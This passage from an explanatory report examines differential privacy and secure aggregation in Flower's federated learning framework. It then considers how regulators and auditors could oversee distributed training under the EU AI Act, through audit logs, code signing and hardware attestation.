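where z is the noise multiplier, S the clipping limit and m the number of clients sampled. Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.dp_fixed_clipping* (2025) calculates the noise from the same three numbers and recommends a multiplier of at least 1 for strong privacy.

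With z and S both at 1, the noise's standard deviation, σ, is 0.1 for 10 clients and 0.001 for 1,000. The protection is the same because each client's largest possible effect on the average shrinks in the same proportion, but the noise damages the model far more with 10 clients. In a model with a million weights, the noise has a total length of about σ × 1,000, which is 100 for 10 clients and 1 for 1,000. The average update can't be longer than 1, so for ten hospitals the noise in each round would be at least a hundred times larger than the update.

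The formula also assumes that all clients count equally, which they don't in ordinary federated averaging. In the first section's example, the hospital had 91% of the influence, but the formula for two clients allows for only 50%, so the noise would be too small to protect the hospital as promised. The noise is also too small when fewer clients reply than the developer specified, because the code logs a warning and keeps using the original number.

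### Who adds the noise?

Flower's *Use Differential Privacy* describes three options, which differ in who must be trustworthy and whose data they protect.

| Option | Where the noise goes in | Requires trust in | Protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | At the server, after averaging | The server | Each client's whole contribution, from those who see the new model |
| Local | At the client, before sending | The client's own software | Each client's update, from the server as well |
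| Per-record, with the Opacus library | At the client, during training | The client's own software | Each training record, from the server as well |

If the clients are phones, protecting a client usually means protecting one person, but a hospital's update reflects thousands of patients. Central noise would hide the hospital's entire contribution, which is more than most patients need and greatly reduces accuracy. Per-record noise is usually a better fit, because one patient among thousands has little influence and takes less noise to hide. But a patient with twenty records gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests, because the guarantee covers only one record.

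With local noise, clients don't have to trust the server, but the averaged update is much noisier than with central noise. For a sensitivity (the most an update can change) of 1, an ε of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, Flower's formula gives each client's noise a standard deviation of about 4.8. Averaging over 1,000 clients reduces this to 0.15, whereas central noise with the same ε and δ would have a standard deviation of 0.0048.

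### Privacy loss adds up

Each round releases another result computed from the same data, so the privacy loss grows. For T rounds of the noise described above, a standard upper bound is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{T}{2z^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{z}$$

With a noise multiplier of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, ε is 5.3 after one round and about 59 after 50 rounds, which guarantees practically no privacy. Keeping ε at 10 over 50 rounds would require a multiplier of about 4. Flower's recommendation of "1.0 or higher" is therefore misleading without a number of rounds. Sampling a small random group from many clients each round would reduce the privacy loss considerably, but a federation in which the same ten hospitals take part in every round can't benefit from that.

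For a long time, Flower did not calculate this total. When Tarron asked on the company's forum, in *Questions about DP in Flower*, how to obtain ε and δ, a reply said this was "not yet possible" and required another library. Flower (2026) announced that from version 1.35, released on 25 August 2026, strategies with a fixed clipping limit can track the cumulative loss and stop before it exceeds a maximum. The feature is a research preview and requires equal weights for all clients. It does not account for any benefit from random sampling, so it can overstate the loss for large groups of phones. Flower's *Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting* (2026) shows that the maximum is optional. The total applies to clients, not individual records.

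In its guide for version 1.36, Flower still warns that differential privacy is "in a preview phase", as it did in April 2026. It invites anyone who plans to use the feature in production with sensitive data to get in touch for guidance. That advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with Flower's promise on its sales page of everything needed for fully compliant systems.

Recently reported accuracy losses look small but are hard to interpret. *An Interactive Framework for Implementing Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT privately reduced accuracy by 1.33% at an ε of 10 and by 1.9% at an ε of 6. These reductions are relative to another differentially private method, so they don't show how much accuracy an unprotected model would lose if privacy were added. In *FLiPD*, Chandran, Önen and Schneider (2026) combined noise with secure aggregation and reached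 90% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which ordinary networks of the same type get about 99%. Their system also defends against sabotage by clients, so noise may not account for the whole gap.

### Why the two work best together

Secure aggregation stops an honest-but-curious server from running gradient inversion on an individual client's update. It doesn't stop another client from studying the combined model, or a user from extracting text from the finished one. Central differential privacy limits both attacks because the server adds noise before releasing the model, but the server still sees the updates without that noise. NIST considers differential privacy the strongest known form of output privacy and advises combining it with input privacy.

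Using secure aggregation and differential privacy together in Flower requires clients to clip their own updates, because server-side clipping needs access to each update, which secure aggregation prevents. Even then, the server adds the noise only after unmasking, so it still has the exact sum and could run Ngo and colleagues' test on it.

The remedy is for each client to add a small part of the noise before masking its update. With 1,000 clients and z and S at 1, each would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.032. That is far too little to protect an update on its own, but the masks hide each update from the server. In the average, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the same as with central noise, and the server never sees the average without it. This also weakens Pasquini and colleagues' attack. A malicious server can force the other clients' gradients to zero, but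 those clients still add their noise, so the server receives the target's update with the full amount of noise.

*Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes Google's work on this combination for an Android feature that helps people select text. Chandran and colleagues designed their version to preserve privacy even if most clients collude with a server. Flower's guide lists no ready-made option for this combination, and Flower's new privacy tracking covers only noise that the server adds.

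## Does training on distributed private data help or hinder outside oversight?

Before regulators or outside researchers can rely on the defences in the previous section, they must find out whether anyone used them. Outside oversight can cover the training data, the training process, the finished model and its use. Most commercial developers already keep their training data secret, so training on distributed private data should be compared with training on a closed dataset in a company's own data centre. Compared with that, it makes the data harder to check. It could make the training process easier to check, though only with special hardware, and it affects oversight of the finished model and its use much less.

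### The training data

Outsiders can't read a company's closed dataset, but the company can, and a regulator with legal powers can demand to see it. In federated learning, nobody has the whole dataset. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing points out that this prevents anyone from comparing the sources with each other or checking the quality of the data as a whole. If two hospitals have recorded different diagnoses for the same patient, each hospital's data can look fine on its own, and the model learns from both diagnoses.

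An auditor can get around part of this by sending a query to each data holder and collecting only the answers. Suppose three hospitals report how many of their patients are women: 450 of 1,000, 480 of 1,000 and 900 of 8,000. Two of the hospitals have nearly balanced data, but women make up only 18% of the total, a bias the auditor can find without seeing any records. The briefing suggests requesting such statistics and using private set intersection, which finds the records that two datasets share without exchanging the datasets. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) proposes a cryptographic bias check and estimates that it could serve about 100 institutions.

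These checks cover only the questions someone thought to ask. A person reading the files might notice mislabelled scans or stolen documents that nobody was looking for. Simple counts are also accurate only if each hospital reports honestly.

Federated learning does give data holders some control. A hospital in a federation can refuse a new project or stop taking part, whereas one that has handed over a copy of its records must trust the recipient to respect the contract. The briefing counts this control as a benefit for accountability because it helps data holders prevent unlawful reuse. That argument is legal and practical, and is not based on a measured effect. A hospital that wants the finished model is also not an independent auditor.

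### European law when the developer can't see the data

Article 10, one of two sets of rules on training data in the EU's AI Act, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and make sure it is representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Of the two examples in Flower Labs' tutorial, the cancer detector would probably fall into the later group, and fraud detection is not on the Act's list.

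Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which include most large language models. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Most must also keep more detailed records for regulators, including where the data came from, how much they used and how they checked it for bias. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

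Neither article exempts a developer who never sees the data. *Federated Learning Priorities Under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless argues that the Act could bring federated learning into the mainstream. The paper lists co-author Nicholas Lane with both Cambridge and Flower Labs, so the company had an interest in the conclusion. It notes that the draft Act mentioned technology that brings algorithms to the data as a way to comply with privacy rules. It also argues that access to more data holders could reduce bias.

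But the paper concedes that federated learning "cannot easily comply" with Article 10's requirement to examine the data, and that developers will need indirect methods. It also says that when people withdraw consent, deleting their records is simple, but removing the records' influence on the model is harder. Many methods for doing so require the training data or saved copies of each client's model, which the server usually lacks. These concessions are more convincing than the optimism because they come from researchers who favour the technology. The paper used a draft from January 2024, but the final Article 10 still requires the examination.

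It is also unclear who should answer to the regulator. Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, conclude that the server's operator should be the sole "provider", the party responsible under the EU's AI Act, because the Act, unlike Europe's privacy law (the GDPR), has no provision for joint responsibility. That makes the operator responsible for data it can't inspect. They recommend contracts that oblige clients, such as hospitals, to report on their data. However, if the operator dictates too much about how hospitals handle their records, it may count as the controller of those records under the GDPR, with the hospitals working on its behalf.

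Contracts would have to cover inspections too. Article 74 of the final Act entitles authorities to full access to a high-risk system's training data where they need it, including by remote connection. An operator that doesn't hold the data can provide that access only if its clients have agreed to open their systems. Ten hospitals might sign such a contract, but getting a million phone owners to do so would be impractical.

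Under privacy law, the updates themselves may be personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing says the controller must decide this case by case, by asking whether someone could extract information about an individual from what the participants exchange. The Supervisor warns against assuming that updates are anonymous, but adds that reconstruction may be impossible in most cases. That seems too reassuring when a few organisations fine-tune a language model on short texts, given how much text researchers have recovered in that setting. If the updates are personal data, the server's operator needs a legal basis for processing them. This would help oversight, because a data-protection authority could then investigate the operator as well as the hospitals.

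### What Flower's records can show

Flower offers several tools for checking the training process, and the most useful is a review system for code. Flower Labs' *Introducing App Verification on Flower Hub* (2026) describes it as a preview feature of the company's online store for federated apps. A reviewer downloads an app's code bundle, inspects it and signs it. A hospital can then block any app that lacks a signature from a reviewer it trusts. Each hospital can choose which reviewers to trust and doesn't have to review the code itself.

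The signature covers a timestamp and the bundle's hash, according to Flower Labs' *Sign Hub Apps*. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the bundle changes, so a developer can't swap in different code after the review. The store builds the bundle on its own servers, as Flower Labs (2026) explained, so anyone who reads only the developer's original source code must trust that step. Since version 1.32, Flower has also by default let the server install an app's software libraries when the app runs. The bundle's hash doesn't cover those libraries, a gap reviewers could miss, so they should check that the bundle specifies exact versions.

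Audit logs, a paid enterprise feature that the server's operator must switch on, record actions after the fact. According to Flower Labs' *Configure Audit Logging*, each entry has fields for the time, the user or client, the action, the run, the code hash and whether the action succeeded. In the guide's example of a client collecting a message, the run and code hash fields are empty. Since April 2026, federation members have also been able to inspect run details, follow logs and stop runs.

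| Record | What a third party can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's signature | Who approved an exact version of the code | How carefully they read it |
| Code hash of a run | Which version the server launched | Whether every client ran it unaltered |
| Audit log | Who did what on the server, and when | Which data the clients used, and whether the operator changed the log |

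A company that trains centrally could keep similar logs, so federated learning's only real advantage here is that hospitals can block code. The operator also writes the logs, so an auditor who suspects the operator would need evidence that the operator could not have written.

Privacy can also hinder quality control. Defences against sabotage usually look for unusual updates from individual clients, but secure aggregation hides each client's updates from the server, including any harmful ones.

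### How hardware could prove what happened

A promise to use differential privacy is hard to check from outside, because a model trained with too little noise looks much like one trained with enough. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) observes that researchers have paid little attention to verifying that private training ran as claimed. Trusted execution environments could help, since the hardware can attest to which code it ran.

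Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024), in *VerifiableFL*, designed a system that produces this evidence throughout training:

1. Each hospital commits to its dataset by publishing a hash of it.
2. Every task, such as local training, adding noise or averaging, runs in a separate protected environment.
3. After each task, the hardware signs a record containing hashes of the input, the code and the output.
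4. An auditor links the records by matching each task's output to the next task's input.

Suppose a hospital's training task produces an update with hash A, and the noise task turns it into one with hash B. The server's averaging record should list B among its inputs. If it lists A instead, the hospital skipped the noise. The auditor can discover this without seeing the patients' records or the update. The auditor can likewise confirm that a dataset went through a filter for personal information, or that nobody changed it between rounds.

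The records prove that particular code processed particular files, but not that a diagnosis was correct, that the hospital had consent, or that it didn't leave out inconvenient patients before making the commitment. A filter can also run as intended and still miss data it should have caught.

Guo and colleagues tested their prototype, which extends Nvidia's Flower rival, NVFlare, with four clients. Training slowed by less than 10% for every model, including GPT-2, except a very small image model, which spent little time on training and slowed by 29%. Filtering the text for harmful content added 2% to GPT-2's training time. The experiments measured only speed, so the argument that an auditor would catch cheating is based on the system's design. The team also had to emulate part of the attestation, because AMD doesn't allow outsiders to modify its processors' firmware.

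The protected environments are designed to hold no secrets, so side-channel attacks, which steal secrets, can't help anyone forge these records. But the system doesn't make the updates private, and a federation would still need secure aggregation or noise for that. An auditor must also trust the chip maker's signing keys and know which code hashes to accept.

Google's system, announced on 2 October 2026, offers both privacy and proof, but it abandons the idea that data stays where it is. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how phones upload their raw training data in encrypted form:

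1. A key service, running in protected hardware, gives the phone an encryption key.
2. The phone checks a public log for the key service's software and for a policy listing every program that may ever process the data.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to protected hardware running a listed program.
5. That program trains the model, adds the noise for differential privacy and releases only the protected results.

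Anyone can read the log and the programs, even if they don't own a participating phone. In Google's older system, outsiders could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on a phone, but they had no way to check the server.

The new system also works better. When training a Japanese keyboard model, the old system used data from only 8.5 million phones over 38 days because many phones were never selected or couldn't finish the work. The new one collected data from 17.8 million in about six days. A new English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as well with it as with the previous model. Its privacy loss was only a third as large by Google's measure. Converted to ε at a δ of 1 in 100,000, the figures are about 3.4 for the new model and 6.1 for the old one.

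Google has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way. Flower's Lizzy is 700 times larger. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need protected graphics processors and faster communication between machines.

Users must still trust the hardware, and the paper acknowledges that current versions have known weaknesses. A flaw could be more damaging here than in ordinary federated learning, because Google's servers hold the encrypted raw data and not just updates. Users also depend on the phone's software to check the log properly, and on someone competent to read the published programs. Some of the code that processes each user's data can remain secret, but according to the paper, an auditor can confirm from the public program that this code can't weaken the privacy guarantee, except through known problems such as side channels.

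The same design could restore some of the ability to check data that is lost in federated learning. A published program could search all the uploads for duplicates or measure bias across them, then release only a protected total. Google's system can run such programs, but the paper reports no audit of this kind, and the program would have to be on the list before people uploaded their data.

### Can regulators find the training?

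Some proposals for governing AI rely on the fact that training a powerful model takes a large, visible cluster of processors. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that this may not last. New methods let groups of processors exchange data up to 500 times less often, so a developer could split a training run between several cloud companies and keep each part below the level that attracts attention. Cloud companies might notice the regular traffic between sites, but only if they share information. In one training run over the internet, the sites synchronised just once every 38 minutes.

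This concern comes from distributing the computation, so it applies equally to models trained on public text. Private data adds to it mainly by giving developers another reason to spread training across sites. Splitting a run doesn't change a developer's legal duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, wherever they happened.

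Kryś and colleagues include Flower Labs in a list of startups working on decentralised training, but its published experiments used far less computation than the threshold. The largest model in the *Photon* paper used 32 processors for an estimated 96 hours. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ operations per second for each processor, the total would be about 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of the threshold.

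The paper also raises the risk that nobody could shut down a network with no central coordinator. Ordinary federated learning has a server whose operator can stop the training. The problem would arise if groups moved to networks in which participants coordinate directly, which no project had fully achieved when the paper appeared.

These are arguments about where the technology is heading, and nobody has measured how many training runs regulators would miss. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the largest runs could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to keep their lead, since the new methods don't reduce the total computing power a model needs.

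### The finished model and its use

An auditor can query a finished model the same way whether its training data was in one place or a hundred. The main difference is in testing whether the model repeats its training data. A central developer can search its own dataset for a suspicious passage. In a federation, the auditor would have to send the passage to every client and ask each to search its files, which could expose any personal details in the passage.

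Federated methods have a clearer advantage in evaluation. A hospital that can't publish its patient records could still run a model on them and report how often the model was right. The result would be a better measure of the model's value to doctors than a score on a public exam, and the developer would find it harder to train on the answers.

FlowerBench, whose tasks run on customers' own systems, applies this idea to office work. According to *Introducing Endeavor 1.0*, organisations that opt in contribute long tasks involving their real tools and rules, and the results have guided Endeavor's post-training and work on the software around it.

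FlowerBench is a sensible development tool, but not an outside audit. Flower Labs runs the programme, has a commercial interest in the results and can decide which ones to publish. Its launch post gives Endeavor's scores on four public benchmarks but none from FlowerBench. The company also used the results to improve the model, so a high score on the same tasks would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones. In an audit, someone independent would have to choose the tasks, keep them secret from the developer, record which version of the model they tested and publish the results even if they were bad.

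Oversight of a model's use depends on who runs it. If Flower Labs hosts Endeavor for a bank, the company can look for misuse and a regulator can ask it for records. If the bank hosts the model privately, Flower Labs may see nothing, and the regulator has to ask the bank for records. The same is true of any model that customers can run themselves, including one trained in a single data centre.
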